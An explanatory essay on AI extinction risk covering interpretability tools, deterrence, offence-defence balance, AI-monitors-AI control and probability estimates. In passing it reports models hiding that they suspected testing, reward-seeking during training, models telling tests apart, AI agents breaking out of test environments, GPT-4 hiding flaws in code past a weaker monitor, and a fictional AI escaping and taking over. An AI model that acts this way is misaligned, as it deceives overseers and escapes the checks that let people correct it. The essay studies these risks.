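Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to translate a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, into English. They train one copy of a model to turn a list of these numbers into a written description, and a second copy to recover the original numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry useful information.

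When Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. In another experiment, AI investigators with the translation tool did better than those without it at working out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. However, the training rewards descriptions for letting the second copy recover the numbers, not directly for being true, so the researchers checked their main findings by other methods.

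Tools like this are becoming more important because models' written reasoning is becoming less useful. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its steps. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also acknowledges that AI systems, including Claude, have acted in ways their developers did not want, and that some of these actions affected real people.

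Anthropic's team once aimed to understand networks completely. According to Lindsey, this has proved difficult, and the team now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change in 2025, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that translate internal activity into text, but it doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

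These tools can sometimes show what a model is thinking about at a given moment, which could expose a plan already under way. Predicting from that moment what the model would do with far more power is much harder, because it may never have considered the question. People often can't predict this about themselves either.

### From current models to a superintelligence

The experiments support the conclusion that good behaviour during training doesn't prove that a system trained in this way has the intended goal. A superintelligence built with similar methods would have the same problem, and the problem could be worse because the system would be better at working out what graders want. The rise in reward-seeking during o3's training is some evidence for this, although it comes from one training run.

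The evidence doesn't show that a superintelligence would aim to kill everyone, or even that it would be indifferent to human lives. No study has measured how often training produces a goal that would lead a powerful AI to kill people. The good behavior of current models is also limited evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. Current models may behave decently because they learned decent values, because they expect people to check their work, or because they can't yet gain much by behaving badly. The first reason would still apply to a superintelligence, but the other two might not.

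Developers might also use different training methods by then, which could make the results for today's models irrelevant, whether those results are reassuring or worrying. Even with the same methods, both abilities and tendencies might shift suddenly as models grow, as Anthropic warns in its report.

The most useful experiment would be to give an AI a real opportunity to take over and see whether it did, but a takeover could not be undone. Researchers can stage a false opportunity instead, but the AI has to believe it is real. Højmark and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could already tell when a simpler choice, between what a user wanted and what a grader wanted, was a test. In their example, it submitted the code that the user wanted.

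## Could defences and deterrence keep up?

The intelligence that helps an attacker find weapons also helps a defender find protection. An AI that can find flaws in software can tell the owners how to repair them, and one that understands diseases well enough to design them can probably design vaccines too. Whether the defender keeps up depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend. Researchers often express it as a ratio of costs. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome defences that cost $1 million, the ratio is three to one in the defender's favour.

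Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that the balance depends on who is fighting, how, and for what. Nuclear missiles, for instance, make it easy to destroy a city but are little help in governing one.

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, finds it reassuring that the rate of deaths in conflict shows no clear long-run trend, despite centuries of new weapons. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance between offence and defence. For example, nuclear weapons made cities much easier to destroy than to protect, but they have killed nobody in war since 1945 because their owners haven't used them.

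### Software

AI could greatly increase the effort that both sides put into a conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that this often helps the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, a wall along half a border does little good, because an army can go round it, as the Germans went round France's Maginot Line in 1940. Extending the wall along the whole border makes it much more than twice as useful.

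Their model of software works in a similar way. Suppose a program has N unknown flaws. An attacker finds A of them at random, while a defender separately finds and repairs D. The attacker can expect to be left with

A × (N − D) ÷ N

usable flaws. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has about 9 left to use. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. But if each finds 90, the number falls back to 9, and if both find all 100, the attacker has none.

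Defenders do better if both sides' AI tools tend to find the same flaws, and worse if programmers keep adding new ones. Defenders also have to install patches on every computer. In 2017 the WannaCry malware locked the files on more than 200,000 computers, two months after Microsoft released a patch. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage against infrastructure that runs on unpatched software. Even so, software is one of the better cases for defenders, because a patch costs almost nothing to copy and AI could help to write and install it.

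### Disease

Hendrycks and colleagues also think attackers have the advantage with disease. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed a vaccine within days. But no country approved a vaccine that had passed a full-scale trial until December, by which time the disease had killed about 1.5 million people. Testing and manufacturing took most of those months, so a cleverer designer would not have saved much time.

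Delay is dangerous because infections multiply. If cases double every three days, a response that comes 30 days late faces about a thousand times as many (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The most useful defences are therefore those that work before anyone has identified the disease, such as good masks, indoor air filters, and shelters with their own food. AI could help design them, but people would have to build them before an attack, and the attacker would choose when to strike.

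### Missiles

Large explosives are harder still to defend against. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a standard model of missile defence in which an attacker launches A missiles and the defender divides D interceptors equally among them. If each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its target, the expected number of missiles that get through is

A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

Suppose each interceptor works 80% of the time and the defender fires two at every missile. About 4 missiles in an attack of 100 would get through, or 40 if both sides built ten times as many weapons. This model was originally about protecting a warship, but if the missiles carried nuclear warheads aimed at cities, even 4 would be a catastrophe.

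A superintelligence could help the defender by making interceptors more accurate. At 99% accuracy, firing two interceptors at each missile would probably stop every missile in an attack of 1,000. But a superintelligence could also help the attacker build better decoys. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat a missile shield even if a superintelligence had designed it. The United States spent about $30 billion on President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles and never built one.

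Defensive drones might do better than interceptors, because they can hover near a target and attack several enemies in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible, but far from certain, that very large swarms would eventually favour the defender.

### Why has nobody used nuclear weapons since 1945?

Nobody can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, so the world has depended on the owners of nuclear weapons choosing not to launch one. The small number of owners has helped. The material for a bomb is so difficult to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have had one.

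States can also usually tell who launched an attack, because they can see where a missile came from. By the mid-1960s, each superpower could have destroyed the other even after a surprise attack, because enough of its weapons would have survived, especially those on submarines. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), notes that American war plans before then leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis.

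Luck probably helped too. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. Scholars disagree about how close such incidents came to causing a war, but the two superpowers and their allies had tens of thousands of warheads at the time.

### Would the same things restrain an AI?

Scarce materials would slow an AI trying to build nuclear bombs. They would be less of an obstacle to a cyberattack, or to a self-replicating weapon that needed only a small starting quantity. The number of people or groups with such an AI could also grow quickly, because a thief can copy an AI system, unlike uranium. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) identifies the lack of a clear American strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI systems as a significant gap.

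It might also be hard to know whom to punish. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that an AI could imitate another country's methods or attack through a swarm of machines with no clear operator. A state that retaliated against the wrong country could start a second war.

An AI has no population or territory of its own, so a threat to bomb cities would not deter it unless it cared about the people in them. But it would need computers and electricity. If instrumental convergence is right, almost any goal would give it a reason to avoid destruction, so people could deter it for as long as they could credibly threaten its hardware. The threat would stop working once the AI had hidden copies of itself or could replace whatever people destroyed. Carrying out the threat could also harm people, since hospitals and banks might depend on the same data centres.

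Deterrence requires a threat to retaliate against an attack and a promise to leave the other side alone if it doesn't attack. States that don't launch a nuclear attack can expect their enemies not to launch one either. An AI that expected people to shut it down whatever it did would have little to lose by attacking.

### Vulnerable and friendly worlds

Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials, and that Szilard discovers this in 1933. Szilard can't persuade other physicists to abandon their research without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the government bans nuclear physics, people wonder what it is hiding. Eventually the secret gets out, and hundreds of people might each destroy a city out of hatred, for money or just to see what would happen. Physicists had to study the problem before anyone knew that real nuclear bombs would be so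 hard to make.

From this he develops the vulnerable world hypothesis. It holds that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventing their use. At present:

- police can't reliably stop every small group that secretly prepares an attack;
- no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict;
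- a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no technology could cause extinction. He considers whether it is true an open question, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

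A world can be vulnerable even without fanatics. If a new technology made nuclear submarines easy to track, ordinary governments might strike first in a crisis because they feared losing their own weapons if they waited.

Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) proposes a rough opposite of that hypothesis, called the friendly world hypothesis. It holds that people are extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and world politics stay as they are. Both hypotheses could be true, for example if the worst future technology were almost certain to kill a fifth of humanity but not to end civilisation. Nielsen regards them as two ends of a range.

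Nielsen thinks most people assume the world is friendly without having considered the alternative. He imagines a planet covered in flammable metal dust, with an atmosphere in which ordinary fires can't burn. Its inhabitants might live there safely until they learned enough chemistry to start a fire that consumed everything. Nielsen hasn't done detailed calculations to check that such a planet is possible. His example shows how a long record of safety could mislead people about a danger that takes new knowledge to create.

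If methods of destruction that need few resources exist on Earth, a superintelligence would probably be good at finding them. If they don't, it would have to rely on armies, factories or human helpers, which people could more easily detect and resist.

Whether defences could keep up depends on how society prepares as well as on the laws of physics. Fire, for example, is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire brigade. Bostrom therefore recommends developing protective technologies before dangerous ones where possible. Nielsen adds that markets supply too little protection, because people benefit from it whether or not they pay.

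Bostrom thinks that protecting people from most of these dangers would require both much stronger policing, with close surveillance of everyone, and much stronger global governance. He doesn't argue that the benefits would necessarily outweigh the harms. A system that could watch everyone would also be very valuable to a dictator or a misaligned AI. Nielsen asks whether people could design surveillance that stops catastrophes while protecting freedom, but he has no detailed design.

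### The arithmetic of many holders

A small chance that any one holder will use a weapon can become a large one when there are many holders. Suppose 100 actors each have a 0.1% chance of using a catastrophic weapon in any year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5% a year.

| Number of holders | Chance of use within one year | Chance of use within ten years |
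|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.99% |

To keep the combined risk below 0.1% a year, each of 100 holders could pose a risk of no more than about 1 in 100,000 a year.

The nuclear record can't establish that anyone is that reliable. Counting each state's years separately, nuclear-armed states have gone roughly 500 years without using the weapons in war since 1945. If the chance of use were 0.1% per state each year, the probability of a record this good would be 61%. If it were 0.6%, the probability would be only 5%. The record is therefore evidence against a chance much above 0.6%, but it is compatible with one that would be disastrous if 100 actors had the weapons.

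Real decisions aren't independent, because one attack could provoke others, while fear of retaliation could make every holder more careful. If defences stopped nine attacks out of ten, the yearly chance of a successful attack by any of the 100 holders would fall from 9.5% to about 1%, which would still be too high if one success could kill everyone.

### AIs that check other AIs

Some people propose using other AIs to defend against a dangerous one. Tabarrok sums up this view in an invented exchange where LeCun says, "My good AI will take down your rogue AI". Defending systems could repair software, look for suspicious purchases and monitor one another. If they had most of the world's computers, a single dangerous system would start at a disadvantage.

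There is some evidence that a weaker system can help check a stronger one. In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues tested ways to stop GPT-4 from hiding deliberate flaws in programs it wrote. In one method, a weaker model, GPT-3.5, picked out the most suspicious programs and rewrote them, which prevented most of the sabotage. But the gap between those two models was small compared with the gap between today's systems and a superintelligence.

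AI defenders would face the same offence-defence balance as human ones. A friendly superintelligence might identify a new disease within hours but still need months to protect everyone, and it might have no way to stop a large missile attack. To act quickly, it would need access to networks, laboratories and perhaps weapons, which would make it more dangerous if its goals turned out to be bad.

The defenders might also fall behind. If AI capabilities doubled every month, an AI three months ahead of the defenders would be eight times as capable. Having many AIs wouldn't help if similar training gave them the same faults, or if they agreed to cooperate against people. The proposal works best when several systems have similar abilities but different weaknesses, and can't easily conspire. Companies could work towards all three conditions, but commercial competition doesn't guarantee any of them.

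### Deterrence over AI projects

States might instead prevent each other from building a dangerous superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call their version of this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that recalls mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation that helped to prevent war between the superpowers. They expect that a state with the only superintelligence could dominate its rivals, so the rivals would sabotage any project to build one before it succeeded. The rivals might begin with hacking and, if that failed, bomb the data centres. A government that expected this would have a reason not to start such a project.

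Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not advocating attacks. They want states to make it more stable by agreeing on inspections, explaining what would provoke them to act, and escalating in steps. Their main example of a project that should provoke sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs carry out AI research without people.

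Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI research becomes automated gradually, so a government might never see a clear moment to act. Sabotage intended to prevent a war could also start one. US nuclear policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

Spies could mistake a rival's large computing project for a bid for superintelligence, prompting a needless attack, or they could miss a real bid, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) explains. They can look for chips and data centres, but better algorithms are harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed relatively little computing power.

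Another objection is that sabotage might only delay a project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have. Developers can also keep copies of a model and resume training elsewhere. Researchers at RAND add that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well carry on.

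Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM relies on preventing a project from succeeding, not on punishing an attack afterwards, so it can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. They also argue that a state would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would slow its research. A threat, they add, can be effective without stating exactly what would trigger it. American generals, for example, haven't specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and no enemy has shut down the national power grid with a cyberattack. In their view, the danger of war comes from the race to superintelligence and would be greater without agreed rules.

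That is a reasonable defence of having some rules, but it doesn't address the objection about delay. A few extra years would be valuable only if people used them to make AI safer or reach a lasting agreement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects MAIM to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will make dangerous projects easier to build. It also warns that competing states would want AI systems that strongly favour their own side and police their rivals, and that this might encourage the power-seeking that people fear in a superintelligence.

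MAIM would also do little against a superintelligence that already existed. MAIM works by threatening governments, and an AI that had copied itself to other computers could survive the destruction of the data centre where it began. MIRI therefore wants states to act much earlier, by limiting the production of advanced chips or how many anyone can gather in one place. Such limits would be easier to monitor but would delay some of AI's benefits.

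Other researchers put less weight on sabotage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes that states restrain themselves and reassure one another. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. This strategy could reduce the temptation to attack first, but a state that survived its rivals' AI could still lose control of its own.

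## How do destructive power and uncertain goals add up to a probability?

A superintelligence would cause extinction only if several things all happened. Let B be the event that people build one, and G that its goals conflict with human survival. Let M be the event that it has the means to act on those goals and nobody stops it, and E that everyone dies as a result. The probability of the whole sequence is

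P(B) × P(G | B) × P(M | B, G) × P(E | B, G, M).

The vertical bar means "given", so P(G | B) is the chance that a superintelligence has bad goals, given that people have built one.

Because the probabilities are multiplied, neither destructive power nor unpredictable goals is enough alone to create an extinction risk. The product would be zero if a superintelligence could certainly kill everyone but had no chance of having goals that conflicted with human survival, or if it certainly had such goals but had no way to act on them.

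The more powerful an AI system is, the surer people also need to be that its goals are good. Suppose a society will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance that a new system causes extinction. If a system with bad goals would have a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, the society can accept a 10% chance that the goals are bad. If that 0.1% rises to 50%, the acceptable chance of bad goals falls to 1 in 5,000. So if a company's systems became more powerful while its training methods stayed equally reliable, the risk of extinction would rise.

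If we assume that a superintelligence exists, three factors remain. If each is 0.3, the risk is 0.3³, or 2.7%. Doubling each to 0.6 makes the risk eight times as large, or 21.6%. Moderate disagreements about each factor can therefore produce a large disagreement about the risk.

### When the factors are linked

The figure of 2.7% is correct only if each 0.3 already assumes that the earlier steps have happened. It is easy to estimate each factor separately instead, and this can give the wrong answer. Suppose all three factors are 0.5 in half of the possible worlds and 0.1 in the other half. Each factor still averages 0.3, but the average risk is

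(0.5³ + 0.1³) ÷ 2 = 0.063,

or 6.3%, more than twice as high. Bad news about one factor is also bad news about the others. If the AI turns out to have bad goals, the chance that this is one of the dangerous worlds rises from 50% to 83%, and the chance that nobody can stop the AI rises from 30% to 43%.

Rapid progress could make bad goals and weak defences more likely to occur together, because it would leave less time both to get an AI's goals right and to build defences. The opposite could also happen. If early systems behaved badly enough to frighten governments, people might be best prepared in the scenarios where bad goals were most likely. Multiplying the average probability of bad goals by the average probability that defences fail would then overstate the risk.

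A single chain of probabilities also can't cover every route to disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying the same factors in every case, because people could misuse an AI that did exactly what they asked, and the factor for its goals would then be irrelevant. Each route needs its own calculation. Five independent routes with a 2% risk each would give a combined risk of 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%.

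### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 caused by AI systems that outperform the best humans at some important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
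|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
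| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022, a year after first sharing the report, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Neither figure estimates the probability of extinction, because none of the steps requires everyone to die. If only half of these catastrophes killed everyone, the 5% estimate would imply an extinction risk of about 2.5%.

Dividing the question into steps did not bring people closer to agreement. Among the reviewers who filled in their own numbers, the philosopher David Thorstad arrived at 0.00002% (one in five million) and Soares at more than 77%.

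### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity might survive. They describe four:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

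Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the risk is the product of each one's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. The table shows some of the paper's combinations.

| Chance of success | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | "Alignment fan" | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
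| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| **Risk of destruction** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **65.6%** |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues reject strong optimism because each survival story faces serious difficulties. A ban, for example, would have to last for thousands of years while every country had a reason to break it. They conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Someone who gave the two plateaus together an 80% chance would have to be at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight to put the risk below 5%.

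This approach is a reply to people who dismiss stories of doom as speculation, since the stories in which humanity survives are speculative too. But the result depends on how many survival stories are on the list. At 50% each, four stories give a 6.25% chance of doom, while six would give 1.6%. Cappelen and colleagues mention a few others, including one in which hostile AIs keep each other in check, but treat them as special cases of the four. Therefore 50% is not a neutral starting point here, just as it isn't for an AI's unknown goals.

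Besides extinction, the 5% includes a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices.

### Can long chains and vivid stories mislead?

Yudkowsky thinks that multiplying probabilities along a long chain of steps makes events look too unlikely, and he calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples is a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to roughly 2%. Trump won the nomination, though one surprise can't prove that 2% was wrong. But a candidate who clears the first few hurdles is probably stronger than he seemed, so his chances at the later ones should rise.

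Caution about extreme numbers can have a similar effect. If each of ten steps is 99% likely given the earlier ones, the whole chain is 90% likely. Someone who enters 90% for each step to avoid seeming overconfident gets 35%. Soares argues that survival also requires many things to go right. If it required six, each with an 80% chance given the earlier ones, humanity would have a 26% chance of surviving. Long chains can therefore make either survival or disaster look unlikely, depending on which one the author divides into steps.

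Vivid stories can make an event seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break was. The added detail made the break easier to imagine, and the second group gave estimates about three times as high, even though an invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break for any reason.

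Yudkowsky and Soares's book contains three chapters of fiction in which an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic, improves itself into a superintelligence and takes over the world. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that people could stop Sable at each obstacle it overcomes. In the story, the company that builds Sable does no real safety testing, and nobody suspects an AI of causing the pandemic. Kraus finds this implausible in a world where AI has already caused serious trouble.

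Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that they are predicting the outcome, not the steps that lead to it, just as someone can predict that a person will lose to Stockfish at chess without predicting the moves. This fairly answers anyone who thinks a hole in the story refutes their argument. But it also means that the story adds almost nothing to the probability, which still depends on the questions Kraus says they leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what people will do before anyone builds one.

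### What AI researchers think

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an early survey, found that experts saw about a one in three chance that machines with human-level abilities would prove "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. That category is much broader than extinction.

The most widely quoted figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In one question of the October 2023 survey, they asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very large numbers. Between 38% and 51% of respondents,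 depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

The 5% is fairly stable. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that three of the four versions of the question produced a median of 5%, and the fourth produced 10%. The fourth asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, which can't be more likely than the same outcome from any AI-related cause. Different researchers answered the two questions, so chance may explain the gap, but it resembles what Tversky and Kahneman found. Wording had a much larger effect elsewhere in the survey. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116.

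O'Donovan and other researchers at University College London think such surveys ask the wrong question, because experts in AI have no special ability to predict its effects. In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name the one thing that worried them most (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3% named existential risks, while about 11% named malicious use. This shows that extinction was not most researchers' main concern, but it doesn't show that they thought extinction very unlikely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might still worry more about harms that seem almost certain.

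A survey's results can depend more on who takes part than on how the questions are worded. Before a public event at Harvard about existential risk from AI, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5%. People who go to such an event are probably more worried than average.

These surveys predate the AI agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. This is a view about policy, which someone could hold whether they put the risk of extinction at 1% or 50%.

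### What forecasters think

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events a few months or years ahead. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, brought 80 of them together with 89 experts for a tournament about threats to humanity. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups spent months trying to persuade each other, but the gap remained.

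A smaller project in 2023 deliberately paired people concerned about AI risk with sceptics. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) notes that some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe over the next 1,000 years, so part of the disagreement is about how soon powerful AI will arrive and how quickly it will change the world.

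Superforecasters' records are a good reason to take their low figures seriously, but those records come from short-term questions. In the 2022 tournament, they expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems did it in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Anyone who thought powerful AI was decades away had a reason to give a low figure for this century, though this doesn't show that the forecasters also underestimated the danger.

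The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a newer panel in May and June 2026, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate estimates for slow and rapid progress. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert sees a 2% chance that by 2100 it will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work, the estimate is 10%. Superforecasters on this panel put the chance of a smaller AI-driven disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, at 70%, slightly higher than the experts' 62%.

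| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| Experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | 10% |

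### Individual estimates

People in the AI industry call their personal estimate of the chance of disaster "p(doom)". Hinton puts his at 10–20%, and Amodei has given 10–25%. According to Axios, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun at below 0.01%. In September 2026 Hubinger wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post (*AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

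These numbers don't all measure the same thing. Amodei's refers to something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which needn't kill everyone. In 2023, Christiano gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only a 20% chance that most people would die in that time. Lists of p(doom) usually quote the 46%.

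There are good reasons for each definition. RAND's researchers counted only extinction because it gave them a clear claim to test. People who care most about humanity's long-term future often include permanent disempowerment because they think it would be nearly as great a loss as extinction. Forecasters like thresholds such as the death of a tenth of humanity because there would be survivors to check the forecast. Problems arise when people compare estimates without considering which definition each one uses.

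Hinton calls such numbers guesses based on gut feeling. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) criticises figures like Hubinger's for sounding scientific although no data support them. That is largely true, since there are no past cases of civilisations building a superintelligence from which to calculate how often they survive. But refusing to give a number doesn't remove the uncertainty, and a government that carries on as before is also acting on a guess. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. Those who know more tend to be more worried, perhaps because the arguments are good or because worried people choose to study them.

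### What can a decision-maker do with these numbers?

Suppose a minister can't tell whether the sceptics' 0.12% or the concerned group's 20% is right, and gives them equal weight. The minister should act on the average, about 10%. Even if the concerned group has only a 5% chance of being right, the weighted average is 1.1%, about nine times the sceptics' figure. Uncertainty about who is right therefore doesn't justify acting on the lowest estimate.

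Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for precaution in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They write that accepting a 10% chance of extinction is "wholly inconsistent with how we manage other risks", since industries such as nuclear power take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the British mathematician Gowers (2026) does not claim to know how large the risk is, but notes that reducing it by just 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average.

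RAND's Michael Vermeer disagrees that people should therefore shut down AI development. He argues in Scientific American that a shutdown makes sense only if people don't care much about AI's benefits, and that they shouldn't give up those benefits to avoid a "potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". This is a stronger objection to a permanent ban than to a delay. Scher and colleagues propose keeping today's safe uses of AI and postponing superintelligence until it no longer carries these risks, though they accept that this could take decades and would mean giving up some benefits.

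A rough calculation shows when delaying superintelligence would be worthwhile. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence could prevent a third of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 20 million more deaths, or about 0.24% of the people now alive. Counting only those people, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.24 percentage points. The delay would need to remove only about a fortieth of a 10% risk, but even eliminating a 0.12% risk would not be enough. Giving weight to future generations would strengthen the case for delay, while a delay that let a more reckless developer take the lead could increase the risk.

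Some decisions depend much less on the exact probability. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better surveillance for pandemics, and research on AI safety, which would all be useful even if AI never threatened anyone's survival. The product formula can also help governments choose between measures, because halving any factor halves the risk, whatever the other factors are. A government could compare the cost of halving the chance of bad goals with the cost of halving the chance that nobody stops the AI, without first agreeing on p(doom).

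Better forecasts are possible too. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project involving Philip Tetlock, whose research identified superforecasters. The project uses AI systems to forecast harms from AI of many sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives. The systems put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Nobody could learn from a wrong forecast of extinction, but within a few years researchers can check the forecasts of smaller harms and see whether the forecasters tend to be too worried or not worried enough.
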